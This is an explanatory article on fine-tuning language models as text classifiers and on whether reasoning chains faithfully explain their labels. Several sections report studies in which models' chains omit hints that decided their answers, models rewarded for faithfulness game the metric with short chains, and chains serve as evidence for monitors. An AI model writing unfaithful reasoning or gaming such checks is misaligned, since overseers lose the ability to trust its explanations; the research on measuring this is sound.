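# Bare labels or written reasoning: what is lost when a language model is fine-tuned as a classifier, and how to recover it

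## Three ways to make a language model classify text

Text classification means sorting text into a fixed set of categories, such as spam or not spam, one patent class or another, or safe or unsafe. A large language model, a neural network trained to predict the next word of a text, can do this after fine-tuning, which is further training on correctly labeled examples. Companies run such classifiers on chatbot traffic to catch harmful requests. Medical researchers have trained them to predict from a hospital discharge note whether the patient will die within 30 days.

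A language model can classify text in three ways. It can use a small added layer to score each label, generate the label as a single word, or write out some reasoning before giving the label. The first two methods produce bare labels, which are fast and often accurate but give a reader no reasoning to check. The choice of method also affects what the model can still do after training and what anyone can later find out about how it reached a decision.

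### From a message to a final hidden state

A programmer whose program hangs might type "How do I kill a Python process?" The right label for this message is "safe". The classifier is a decoder, the kind of model behind most chatbots, which processes text from left to right and predicts what comes next.

A tokenizer first cuts the message into tokens, word pieces from a fixed vocabulary. This message yields about eight, mostly whole words. The model then looks up each token in an embedding matrix, a table with one vector for each vocabulary entry. A typical model with seven billion weights has 32,000 vocabulary entries, vectors of 4,096 numbers, and 32 layers that the vectors pass through, according to Hugging Face's *Llama 2* documentation.

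Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so that the vector at "process" can take in something from "kill" and "Python". A feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. After the last of $L$ layers, its value at one position is

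$$h = x + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \left(\text{attention}_l + \text{feedforward}_l\right)$$

where $x$ is the embedding of the token at that position. This value, $h$, is the final hidden state.

Each position in a decoder can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so at "kill" the model has no access to "Python process", the words that make the message harmless. Only the last position has access to the whole text, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) notes about a decoder of the same width and depth. Classifiers built on decoders therefore usually take $h$ from the last token that is not padding, which software adds to bring short texts to a common length. *Dual-Tuned Experts* (2026) specifies this token for models such as Llama 3. Averaging over all positions instead seems to make little difference. Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2025), in *Fine-Tuning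 Causal LLMs for Text Classification*, tried both on two sets of patents and got results within 0.01 of each other on F1, a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms.

In ordinary text generation, the model then multiplies $h$ by the unembedding, a matrix that produces one score for every entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one, and the model draws its next token from them. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the equations for the whole computation.

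### Two scores from a classification head

A classification head takes the place of the unembedding. In its simplest form it is a matrix $W$ with one row per class and a small constant $b$ for each:

$$z = Wh + b$$

For the Python message, $z$ holds two numbers, one for "safe" and one for "unsafe", and the label with the larger number is the prediction. With a hidden size of 4,096 and two classes, $W$ contains 8,192 weights. They normally start at random values, so the head cannot separate safe messages from unsafe ones until it is trained on labelled examples.

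The training loss is cross-entropy over the classes, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that softmax assigns to the correct class $y$. If the scores are 2 for "safe" and −1 for "unsafe", softmax gives "safe" a probability of 0.95. The loss is then 0.05 if the correct label is "safe" and 3.05 if it is "unsafe", and training moves the weights much further in the second case.

Some heads are larger. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) put an extra layer of about a million weights in front of the final two-way projection in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, on a model with a hidden size of only 1,024. A classifier can also have several heads. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a safety classifier with separate heads for the user's message and the chatbot's response. Training computes the loss for the message once, at the token that closes it, but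 computes the loss for the response at every token, because that head is meant to flag a harmful answer while the chatbot is still producing it.

### One generated label token

The second format adds no weights to the model. The builder wraps the message in a prompt that ends with a cue such as "Verdict:" and trains the model to produce "safe" or "unsafe" as the next token. The original unembedding scores the tokens. In the Llama 2 configuration it has 32,000 × 4,096 weights, about 131 million, or 16,000 times as many as the two-class head. A model of the same width with a vocabulary of 128,000 would need 524 million. The unembedding was learned in the original training, so its weights for "safe" and "unsafe" already reflect how people use those words.

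The loss is again the negative logarithm of a probability, this time of the correct next token:

$$-\log p(\text{safe} \mid \text{prompt})$$

When a model is trained to output a label token, the cross-entropy loss is computed over the entire vocabulary, not just the two labels. Suppose the correct label is "safe", and the model assigns 0.60 to "safe", 0.05 to "unsafe", and the remaining 0.35 to "harmless", "This", "No" and thousands of other tokens. "Safe" has 92% of the two labels' combined probability, but the loss is still 0.51, and training will keep shifting probability from "harmless" to "safe" even though the two words mean the same thing here. Alderete and colleagues identify this as the main difference between what the two formats require. A classification head only requires the two classes to be separable in $h$, while a label token requires $h$ to change until an existing output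 layer produces the right word.

The label does not have to be an English word. *VRLLM* (2026), which classifies database records written out as text, uses the token 0 or 1 as the label and computes the loss on that token alone. If a label has several tokens, the loss is summed over them. Yousefiramandi and Cooney labelled each patent class with a letter followed by the class name, and at test time they allowed the model to generate only strings from the list of classes. Without such a restriction, a label-token classifier can return something that is not a label.

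The label is the only training target, whether it comes from a head or from the vocabulary. Both methods are called label-only training.

### A reasoning chain followed by a label

In the third format, the model writes out reasoning before giving a label. For the Python message it might generate, "The message asks how to stop a running program. 'Kill' is the usual word for that. Label: safe." Researchers call the text before the label a reasoning chain or chain of thought. The model generates the chain one token at a time, with another pass through its layers for each token. When it generates the label, attention can draw on the chain as well as the original message, so the chain can affect the label.

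The examples for this kind of training need chains as well as labels, and most labelled datasets contain none. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *GuardReasoner*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o write them. They gave it each message, the chatbot's response and the correct labels, and asked for the intermediate steps. The result was about 127,000 examples with 3.6 steps each on average. The loss covers the entire target. Writing $X$ for the input, $r_1, r_2, \ldots$ for the tokens of the chain $R$, and $Y$ for a one-token label, it splits into two parts:

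$$-\log p(R, Y \mid X) = -\sum_{t} \log p(r_t \mid X, r_{<t}) \; - \; \log p(Y \mid X, R)$$

The label appears only in the last term. If the chain has 100 tokens, the label is one term of 101, and the other 100 train the model on the wording of the chain.

Generating reasoning also lets a classifier use a written policy as input. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a classifier that takes a policy along with the text to judge, then reasons about how the policy applies to the text. A conventional classifier isn't given the policy, so it has to learn the rules from examples that people marked as safe or unsafe.

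A rationale is a written reason given before or after the label, but it can influence the label only if it comes first. Alderete and colleagues trained some of their models to give the label first and then a one-sentence reason, which cannot change the label already generated. Adding the reason raised the number of tokens that carry loss from 2 per example to an average of 37.

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

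Full fine-tuning is one of two ways to train a model in any of the three formats. It updates every weight in the model, including the embeddings. In the model that Alderete and colleagues used, that meant updating 396 million weights.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes each chosen weight matrix $W$ and adds to it a scaled product of two thin matrices, $BA$. Training changes only the thin matrices. On the same model, they held 8.1 million weights, about a fiftieth of the full number.

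Both methods have to train a new classification head in full because its starting values are random. LoRA usually leaves the unembedding frozen, so a label-token classifier trained this way can change its answer only by changing the hidden state that reaches the unembedding.

### Three costs of a bare label

Complaints about label-only classifiers tend to run together three problems that have different causes.

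The most obvious loss is that the decision comes without a reason. A programmer whose question about Python gets blocked sees only "unsafe", whether the classifier uses a head or a label token. The same weights might still produce a decent explanation if someone prompted for one, so we can't infer from the missing reason that the model is unable to give one.

Fine-tuning a language model as a classifier can change its weights in ways that damage its ability to explain. A loss computed only on labels doesn't measure the quality of the model's prose, so nothing in training prevents an update from making it worse. In *CLSGen*, Yoon, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on classification alone until its text collapsed into meaningless fragments. Freezing the weights beneath the classification head avoids this damage. The first training stage in *Dual-Tuned Experts* does this and fits only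 the head. A language model trained this way would write exactly as before once its unembedding was restored.

The third problem is that replacing the unembedding with a head breaks some of the best-known inspection tools. One is the logit lens, which takes the residual stream partway through the layers and multiplies it by the unembedding, as if the model had stopped there. In a label-token classifier, it could show at which layer "safe" overtakes "unsafe" for the Python message. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) points out that this tool and its main relatives all end in the unembedding, so they fail without it. The paper studies scalar reward models, which are language models with a one-number head that scores responses by human preference, and its library adapts the tools to use the head's weights instead. A two-class head presents the same problem, since its output is not a word.

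A classifier can have any of these problems without the others. A classifier that generates a label token keeps its unembedding, so the logit lens still works, even if training has ruined the model's prose. Adding a classification head to a frozen model leaves its prose intact, but the head bypasses the unembedding, so the logit lens can't be applied to the head's labels.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

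A classifier's written reason for a label may not be the true one. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the decision. They argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation short enough to read simplifies what the model computed.

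One of their examples is a system in which a separate text generator, trained on explanations that people wrote, supplies reasons for a classifier's decisions. Suppose nearly every training message containing the word "process" was an innocent question about computing, and the classifier now labels the Python message "safe" because of that word alone. The generator writes, "The user wants to stop a program, which harms nobody." Any reader would accept this as a correct description of the message, but it is not why the classifier chose "safe". The same classifier would also pass "How do I process stolen credit cards?", and a reader couldn't tell that from the explanation.

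The generator's sentence is a post-hoc explanation, and so is the reason that the models of Alderete and colleagues give after the verdict. Both come after the decision, so they cannot have influenced it. A post-hoc explanation can still be faithful if it happens to describe the process correctly. A reasoning chain comes before the label and can influence it, but it may not be faithful either. The model still attends to the original message when it produces the label, so the label may depend on something in the message that the chain leaves out.

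Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They give the example of a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached explanation for the model's real reasoning. Readers can't catch this fault by reading more closely, because anyone who needs the explanation doesn't know how the model decided and so has nothing to compare it with. Asking people to rate explanations therefore measures plausibility, however expert the people are.

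## Testing how much a reasoning chain reveals

When a model gives only a label, the reader loses whatever its reasoning chain would have shown. If the model would have answered "unsafe" no matter what it wrote first, the chain wouldn't have explained much, and losing it matters less. Researchers can't tell whether the answer depended on the chain just by reading it, so they test this indirectly. They edit a chain and see whether the answer changes, or they plant a cue in the question and see whether it appears in the chain. Some now compare chains with measurements of the model's hidden states.

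### Four edits to a chain

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced four ways to edit a reasoning chain, which researchers still use. The team gave multiple-choice questions from eight collections, including school science, algebra and logic, to a chat model with 175 billion weights. The model wrote 100 chains for each question, averaging about four sentences, and chose an answer after each. The team then edited the chains and had the model answer again.

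The same edits can be applied to a classifier's reasoning. Suppose a marketplace bans offers of prescription medicine, and someone posts "Leftover amoxicillin, 20 capsules, sealed, free to collect." The classifier writes, "The listing offers amoxicillin. Amoxicillin is an antibiotic that needs a prescription. The policy bans offers of prescription medicine, even free ones. Label: unsafe."

The simplest edit is to cut the chain short. The tester removes the last sentence of reasoning, then the last two, then all three, and asks for the label each time. Ley, Tanneru and colleagues (2024), in *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, turn this into a score for a single chain. If $p(f)$ is the probability of the original label when the model sees only a fraction $f$ of the chain, the score is the area above the curve:

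$$1 - \int_0^1 p(f)\,df$$

Suppose the probability of "unsafe" is 0.40 with no chain, 0.45 after one sentence, 0.85 after two and 0.97 after all three. Joining these points with straight lines gives a score of 0.34, and most of the rise comes with the second sentence, the one about prescriptions. For the question about killing a Python process, the probability of "safe" might already be 0.96 before the model writes any reasoning and end at 0.99, which gives a score below 0.03.

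Lanham and colleagues computed the same area from the share of answers that did not change. Their scores ranged from 0.44 on algebra problems to 0.02 on easy science questions. Writing the chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra, but less than 10% on three sets of science questions.

A low score means that the answer was fixed before most of the chain was written, though the chain could still be a correct account of how the model got there. A high score is also ambiguous, because truncation removes facts along with reasoning. *CRoS* (2026) shows how easily a model can exploit this. Models rewarded for chains whose truncation changed the answer wrote only 350 tokens on average and often failed to derive the answer in them, while models rewarded only for correct answers averaged 1,890 tokens.

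Inserting a mistake avoids some of this problem, since the chain keeps its length. The tester replaces the second sentence about the listing with "Amoxicillin is a vitamin that anyone can buy" and lets the model continue from there. If it concludes "safe", the label depends on the chain's statement about the drug. In one of Lanham and colleagues' examples, a changed percentage led the model to compute 6%, which wasn't among the choices, so it picked the nearest, 4.67%.

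If the label stays "unsafe", the model may have ignored the false sentence or corrected it. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, used a second language model to tell these cases apart. Among continuations that still reached the right answer, the share it classed as silently bypassing the error ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on how they worded its instructions. The number of answers that changed is much firmer evidence than any explanation of why the others stayed the same.

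In the paraphrase test, another model rewords the chain without seeing the original question. A chain reworded as "Someone is giving away amoxicillin. People need a doctor's prescription for this antibiotic" should lead to the same label as the original. If it doesn't, the model may have stored information in its choice of words that a human reader would miss. Lanham and colleagues found nearly the same accuracy after paraphrasing, which is evidence against such hidden information. But a failed test means little until someone has checked that the paraphrases preserve the meaning. In *The Reliance Hypothesis*, Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that their paraphrases altered the content substantially and changed the answer twice as often as deliberate one-word mistakes did.

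The last edit replaces the whole chain with dots. The model still gets extra token positions, and so extra computation, but no words to work from. If the dots improved accuracy as much as a real chain, the useful computation would be happening outside the written text. Lanham and colleagues found that the dots did not improve accuracy. If the label for a single item stays the same with the dots, that is a sign that the model didn't need the text of its chain.

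### When an answer depends on its chain

These results vary widely because a model needs its chain for some questions but can answer others without it. Jia and Mu planted errors in chains that had led Gemma-2-9B, a model with nine billion weights, to correct answers. The errors carried through to the final answer in 3.9% of cases on school maths, 22.3% on general exam questions and 40.9% on hard reasoning puzzles. The model's ordinary accuracy on the same three sets was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%.

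That comparison mixed different kinds of error: the edits changed numbers or operations on school maths but inserted false statements on the other sets. Jia and Mu therefore ran matched tests and found that task difficulty mattered far more than the type of edit. Inserting false statements changed 6.5% of answers on school maths, while changing numbers altered 64.5% on difficult arithmetic.

Resck and colleagues found a similar pattern across languages. They gave four models the same exam questions in eight languages and replaced one word of each chain with its opposite. On questions that test knowledge, the edit affected 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba, a language with far less text to train on. A model that remembers a fact in English can answer from memory despite a mistake in the chain, while in Yoruba it more often has to rely on what it wrote. However, only 35% of the Yoruba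 outputs were valid, compared with 97% in English, so the Yoruba result comes from a more selected group of answers.

The effect of model size is harder to interpret. Lanham and colleagues found that on seven of their eight sets, a model with 13 billion weights changed its answer after writing a chain more often than the model with 175 billion. They suggested choosing a smaller model where faithful reasoning matters. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, found the opposite pattern on a task designed to require written steps.

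Xin's task starts with the letters A, B, C and D in four boxes and gives a list of swaps. The model writes down the full arrangement after each swap. Swapping boxes 1 and 2 gives BACD, and then swapping boxes 2 and 4 gives BDCA. If the tester changes the written BACD to CABD before the second swap, a model that works from its own text will arrive at CDBA, while one that has kept track internally will still get BDCA. Every intermediate state has one correct value, so the tester knows what a faithful continuation would be.

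Across the Qwen3 family, the share of answers that followed the edit rose from 16–18% at 0.6 billion weights to 97–100% at 14 billion. It rose from 27% to 98% in Gemma 3 and from 7% to 73% in Llama 3. Small models often fail because they can't do the swaps, but the trend held among capable models even when Xin counted only problems where the model's own steps had been correct before the edit. Without written steps, every capable model scored about 4% on problems with four or more swaps, which is the rate for guessing among 24 arrangements.

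These findings are compatible. A larger model can answer more school science questions without written steps, so its chains there become less necessary. It also gets better at using written steps on problems it can't solve without them. As models improve, fewer problems need a chain. Without one, the post-trained Qwen3 models went from 9% to 58% on problems with just two swaps. Xin tested one artificial task and no model above 14 billion weights, so we can't assume the result holds for the much larger models now in use.

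Two labels from the same classifier can depend on their reasoning chains to very different degrees. A model that has learned that amoxicillin needs a prescription may label a listing for the drug correctly regardless of the chain's content. The written steps would be more useful if the drug were obscure and the policy had many exceptions.

Class balance can also distort the measurement. Xin cites Bentham and colleagues (2024), who showed that much of the apparent unfaithfulness of small models disappears after correcting for their preference for particular answers. A classifier that labels nearly everything "safe" will keep doing so when a tester cuts its reasoning chains, so a builder should look at the results for each label separately.

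Some sentences in a chain may also have no effect on the answer, even when others do. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) tested reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains before answering. It found that steps written after the answer had formed had little or no influence on it, including steps where the model seemed to challenge or recheck its answer. A closing line such as "Checking the policy again, the listing is still prohibited" is therefore weak evidence that any check took place.

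### Planting a hint

Editing a chain can't show what it leaves out, so researchers test for omissions by asking a question twice, once as written and once with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether the hint appears in its chain. For the amoxicillin listing, the tester might add "A senior moderator has already marked this as safe." If the label changes to "safe" and the only reasons in the chain are that the capsules are sealed and free, a reader of the chain couldn't tell that the moderator's opinion had decided the label.

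According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023 and found that hints could steer answers without appearing in the chain. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried six types of hint on two reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

Young extended the test to 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights, using 498 exam questions. In 10,276 cases, a hint changed the model's answer to the one it suggested, and Young measured how often the chain acknowledged the hint in those cases. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the rate was 69.7% overall, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size had almost no relation to its rate. Young also scored the chains with a second method, which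 searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, Claude as judge | Acknowledged, keywords and panel |
|---|---:|---:|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
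| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

For the professor's hint, the acknowledgment rate depends heavily on the definition. A keyword search counts any chain that mentions the professor. Claude was instructed to judge whether the chain relied on the hint to reach its answer, and this stricter test lowers the rate by 43 points. DeepSeek-R1 also scored 74.8% here, nearly twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader standard for acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. Because the rate depends on the hints and the judge as well as the model, someone choosing a classifier can't treat it as a fixed property of the model.

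Which text people keep also matters, because reasoning models write a long working text and then a shorter answer for the user. In a rough keyword count, Young found the hint in about 87.5% of the working texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Anyone who stores only the short explanation beside each label could lose most of the evidence.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that researchers have read too much into missing hints. Since every short explanation simplifies, a chain can be incomplete without being false. They tested whether chains that never mention a hint still carry some of its effect. Write $x$ for the plain question and $x_h$ for the question with the hint, $c$ and $c_h$ for the chains the model writes in each case, and $p$ for the probability of the hinted answer.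 They measured two differences:

$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c)$$

$$\text{effect through the chain} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

The second calculation removes the hint from the question but keeps the chain the model wrote after seeing the hint. When the hint came from a professor, this chain alone raised the probability of the hinted answer for all three small models on all three question sets. The chains therefore helped produce the answer, even though they left out that the hint had suggested it.

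Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many chains per question. With 16 chains, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once, though the other two stayed below 50%. Sampling more chains barely raised the chance of mentioning hints hidden in metadata. Their automatic judge recognised acknowledgments with a precision of only 36% and a recall of 31%, but when they reran their comparisons with other faithfulness tests more strictly, the findings were the same.

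Their argument gives good reason not to dismiss a chain just because it omits something. It is less reassuring to a moderator, who normally sees one chain per decision and wants to know about the senior colleague's note.

### Comparing the chain with hidden states

Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, used a probe to get a second account of a model's reasoning from its hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that uses the hidden state to predict some property of what the model is computing. In the hint task, they trained the probe to recognise when a hint had shifted the model's probabilities. For each new item, they then had yes-or-no answers on whether the probe detected use of the hint and whether the chain acknowledged it.

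They did the same for two-step factual questions and two-digit multiplication. To answer "Who is the mother of the spouse of Hailey Bieber?", for example, a model can first identify Justin Bieber, and the probe checks whether the hidden state contains his name. In multiplication, the probe predicts whether the final sum comes from the intermediate products in the chain. The agreement score is the average of the F1 scores for the "yes" and "no" cases.

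Three models with eight or nine billion weights scored between 0.448 and 0.759 before any extra training. On the factual questions they scored 0.45 to 0.51, while replacing each chain's claim with a coin flip would have scored about 0.41 to 0.48. The most common fault on these questions, occurring in 32% to 54% of them, was that the chain included an intermediate answer the probe couldn't find in the hidden state. On the hint task, when the probe indicated that the hint had driven the answer, Llama 3.1 acknowledged the hint only 29% of the time and Gemma 2 only 23%.

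The team then trained the models to write chains that agreed with the probe. One method fine-tuned only on chains that matched the probe, while two others rewarded both agreement and correct answers. The best method for each model and task raised the score by about a quarter on average. Gemma 2's score rose from 0.448 to 0.689 on factual questions and from 0.574 to 0.729 on hints. Accuracy fell by no more than 0.015 on either of these tasks and improved on multiplication.

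Higher agreement didn't always mean fuller disclosure. When Hong and colleagues followed individual hint items in Qwen3-8B, the largest change was that the model stopped crediting hints that hadn't driven its answer. This makes the chains more accurate, but it doesn't help a reader find hidden influences. In multiplication, the models' answers came to depend more often on the written steps. Among the items whose agreement had improved, altering the intermediate products changed the output in 72% after training, up from 29% before.

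The probes were right on only 83% to 91% of test items, so some of the disagreement is measurement error. Training them on hints or factual questions did little for multiplication, and vice versa. A builder would probably need a probe for each kind of judgment, and would first have to know which influence to look for.

### False reassurance or partial evidence

Researchers disagree about how useful such imperfect chains are. Some argue that an unfaithful chain can be worse than none because it makes a decision look better supported than it is. Jacovi and Goldberg's judge is misled in this way, mistaking a plausible explanation for the model's real reasoning.

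Some evidence suggests that readers respond this way. In experiments on flawed reasoning, *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people's trust mostly followed whether they agreed with the model's verdict. Those who missed an error trusted the model almost as much as people who read a sound chain.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested how explanations affect people's decisions to accept AI answers. They showed people difficult science and maths problems with AI answers, half of them wrong, and assigned 25 people to each type of explanation. People accepted 75.0% of right answers when they saw the reasoning chain, compared with 60.4% when they saw the answer alone. For wrong answers, the rates were 54.0% with the chain and 54.2% without it. On these numbers, the chains helped people recognise correct answers but made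 almost no difference to how often they caught mistakes. This only partly supports the paper's conclusion that reasoning chains make people accept answers whether or not they are correct.

The danger is clearer when people rated a chain as helpful. They accepted the answer in 86.7% of those cases, but their judgments were right in only 55.8%. Explanations written afterwards to defend the answer raised acceptance of wrong answers to 58.0%, while arguments for and against the answer lowered acceptance to 46.9%. With about 100 wrong answers in each group, differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

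The opposing view is that an incomplete chain can still expose an error. Xin cites Emmons and colleagues' (2025) argument that models struggle to hide what they are doing from a monitor when a task requires them to write out their steps. The box-swapping results support part of this, since the larger models' answers almost always followed the text. Jia and Mu, however, argue that on easy tasks the chain doesn't affect the answer, and that on hard ones an error spreads to the answer before a monitor can step in. The second objection applies to a system that acts as it writes, but a moderation team can hold a label back until someone has read the chain.

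The case for keeping chains is strongest for judgments that take several steps. If the classifier passes the amoxicillin listing because it wrote that amoxicillin is a vitamin, a moderator can spot the false statement and question the label. With only the label "safe", the moderator wouldn't see that error. But a chain that looks sound doesn't show that the label is right or that nothing else influenced it, so chains are least suited to helping a team approve labels faster.

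All of these experiments used exam questions, puzzles or sums, so the percentages may not hold for content moderation or medical notes. A builder can measure the chain's value by running the original model on a few hundred labelled items, with and without a chain, and then planting mistakes in the chains. The test has to come before fine-tuning, because label-only training can change the results. If accuracy stays the same without the chain and the planted mistakes rarely change a label, dropping the chain takes away little that would help explain those decisions.

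## Choosing between a head, a label token and a reasoning chain

If planting a mistake in a reasoning chain changes the label, the model is using the chain. The finished classifier still may not need to write one, because a bare label may be just as accurate, or better at separating dangerous cases from harmless ones. The first thing to consider is the task, since there is no point estimating the running cost of a format in which the model can't work out the right label.

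### Labels that need steps in sequence

A model with 32 layers does 32 rounds of computation on a message before it produces a label. In each round it can do a lot of work in parallel, at every position in the text, but a result from layer 20 can only feed layers 21 to 32. A longer message adds positions without adding layers. Heads, label tokens and scalar reward models all share this limit because they use the final hidden state after a single pass.

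A reasoning chain lets a model apply more layers in sequence than a single pass allows. Each token the model generates goes back in at the bottom layer, so the next pass can use a result from the top of the previous one. In a 32-layer model, a chain of 100 tokens lets information travel through about 3,200 layers in succession.

Theorists study this limit by comparing transformers with circuits of logic gates. A transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can compute only what a circuit of fixed depth can. Most theorists believe that no such circuit of reasonable size can evaluate logical formulas with unlimited nesting. *Reasoning or Overthinking* (Vamvourellis and Mehta, 2025) cites Feng and colleagues (2023), who used circuit theory to show that a chain of thought helps transformers of bounded depth with arithmetic.

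Suppose the marketplace that bans amoxicillin listings adopts a longer policy: "No one may sell prescription medicine, except licensed pharmacies. Pharmacies may not sell controlled drugs, except to veterinary practices." A licensed pharmacy then lists tramadol, a controlled painkiller, for veterinary practices only. A written chain would go through four steps:

1. Tramadol needs a prescription, so the ban applies.
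2. The seller is a licensed pharmacy, so the listing is allowed.
3. Tramadol is a controlled drug, so the ban applies again.
4. Only veterinary practices can buy it, so the listing is allowed. Label: safe.

Stopping one step early gives the wrong label. However, a model can check all four conditions in parallel instead of one at a time, then count how many hold before the first one fails. The listing breaks the policy if that count is odd and complies if it is even. A 32-layer model could well learn this shortcut from labelled examples.

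The harder case is one where each step depends on the result of the one before. For example, a seller's trust level might rise or fall with every order, by an amount that depends on the current level, and the label might depend on the level after 40 orders. Xin's box-swapping task has this structure, and without written steps the models tested did no better than guessing once a problem had four swaps. The theory concerns inputs that grow without limit, so a builder can't use it to predict where a particular model will fail. A rough check is to label twenty items by hand. If people have to write down intermediate results to get the labels right, as they wouldn't when deciding whether a film review is positive, the classifier probably needs to as well.

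### Accuracy and false alarms

For most tasks, this doesn't settle the choice, which then depends on which errors do more harm. Two rates measure these errors. Recall is the share of unsafe items that the classifier catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of safe items that it flags by mistake. The classifier scores each item, and the builder picks the threshold above which an item counts as unsafe. Raising the threshold lowers both rates.

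In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) measured how reasoning affects this trade-off on nine benchmarks for safety classification and six for hallucination detection. Hallucination detection means deciding whether a supplied document supports an answer. For safety, they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on the GuardReasoner examples. For hallucinations, they used Lynx, a pair of models that other researchers had fine-tuned for that task. They also tested eight models with no task-specific training, including three reasoning models such as QwQ-32B.

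Each model labelled every item with and without a reasoning chain. In both cases the team supplied the opening of the answer and read the probabilities of the two label tokens, such as "Safe" and "Unsafe". They set the threshold so that the model flagged no more than 1% of the safe or faithful items.

| Model and task | Accuracy with chain | Accuracy without | Recall at 1% false positives, with chain | Recall at 1% false positives, without |
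|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned, safety | 80.6% | 76.9% | 13.8% | 40.0% |
| Lynx-8B, hallucinations | 83.0% | 71.9% | 35.4% | 46.5% |
| Lynx-70B, hallucinations | 86.5% | 76.4% | 52.7% | 55.9% |
| QwQ-32B, safety | 80.6% | 80.4% | 8.1% | 31.7% |
| QwQ-32B, hallucinations | 85.8% | 81.4% | 39.2% | 51.8% |

In every row, reasoning raised accuracy but lowered recall at the strict threshold. The gain in accuracy is less dependable than the drop in recall. On safety, Llama-3-8B without fine-tuning scored 77.7% with a reasoning chain and 80.0% without one.

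At the default threshold of 0.5, the fine-tuned safety model with reasoning had a recall of 76.9% and a false-positive rate of 15.3%. At those rates, in a stream of one million messages, 10,000 of them unsafe, it would catch about 7,690 unsafe messages and wrongly flag about 151,470 safe ones.

| Setting | Unsafe messages caught | Safe messages flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
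| With chain, default threshold | 7,690 | 151,470 | 4.8% |
| With chain, 1% false positives | 1,380 | 9,900 | 12.2% |
| Without chain, 1% false positives | 4,000 | 9,900 | 28.8% |

The setup in the first row would hardly be usable in a service that blocks every message the classifier flags. Of the other two, the one without a reasoning chain catches nearly three times as many unsafe messages for the same number of false alarms. Both might do worse on real traffic, because Chegini and colleagues set a separate threshold for each benchmark, while a live service usually has one threshold for everything.

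Reasoning does better when false alarms do little harm, for example because a person checks every flag. When Lynx-8B was allowed to wrongly flag 15% of faithful answers, it caught 77.9% of hallucinations with a reasoning chain and 71.6% without. At a 5% false positive rate, the safety model's recall was still higher without a chain (62.6%) than with one (46.0%).

The fine-tuned safety model learned from examples with chains, and the team then made it skip the chain. This matters for anyone planning label-only training, because a model trained on labels alone might do better or worse than the figures without a chain suggest.

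### Why a chain makes mistakes look certain

The reasoning chains hurt recall by pushing scores to the extremes. With reasoning, most of the fine-tuned safety model's scores fell below 0.1 or above 0.9, whether the label was right or wrong. When false alarms score as high as real threats, a threshold high enough to remove the false alarms also removes the real threats.

Chegini and colleagues tracked this by stopping a chain after each token and asking for the label. One harmless message was a request for a 60-second YouTube script about making money with AI tools. The probability of "unsafe" started at 9%, rose as the model wrote that some people might be vulnerable to get-rich-quick schemes, and ended at 99%. For false positives in both tasks, the probability of the wrong label rose in the same way on average.

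Part of this is simple probability. Writing $X$ for the message, $R$ for a chain and $Y$ for the label, the model's overall probability of a label is an average over all the chains it might write:

$$p(Y \mid X) = \sum_R p(R \mid X)\, p(Y \mid X, R)$$

Suppose six in ten reasoning chains conclude that a message is unsafe, each giving "unsafe" a probability of 0.99, and the other four give it 0.01. The average is about 0.60, which reflects the uncertainty fairly well. But a classifier that writes a single chain will report either 0.99 or 0.01. That score measures how well the label fits the chain, and gives very little indication of how likely another chain is to reach the opposite conclusion. Averaging over several chains would recover intermediate scores, but would take several times as much compute.

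A remedy that takes less compute is to average the scores with and without a chain. For QwQ-32B on hallucinations, this raised recall at 1% false positives to 58.0%, above either score alone, and kept the chain's accuracy. But averaging isn't reliable. For Qwen2.5-32B on safety, it gave 33.0%, less than the 36.1% from the score without a chain.

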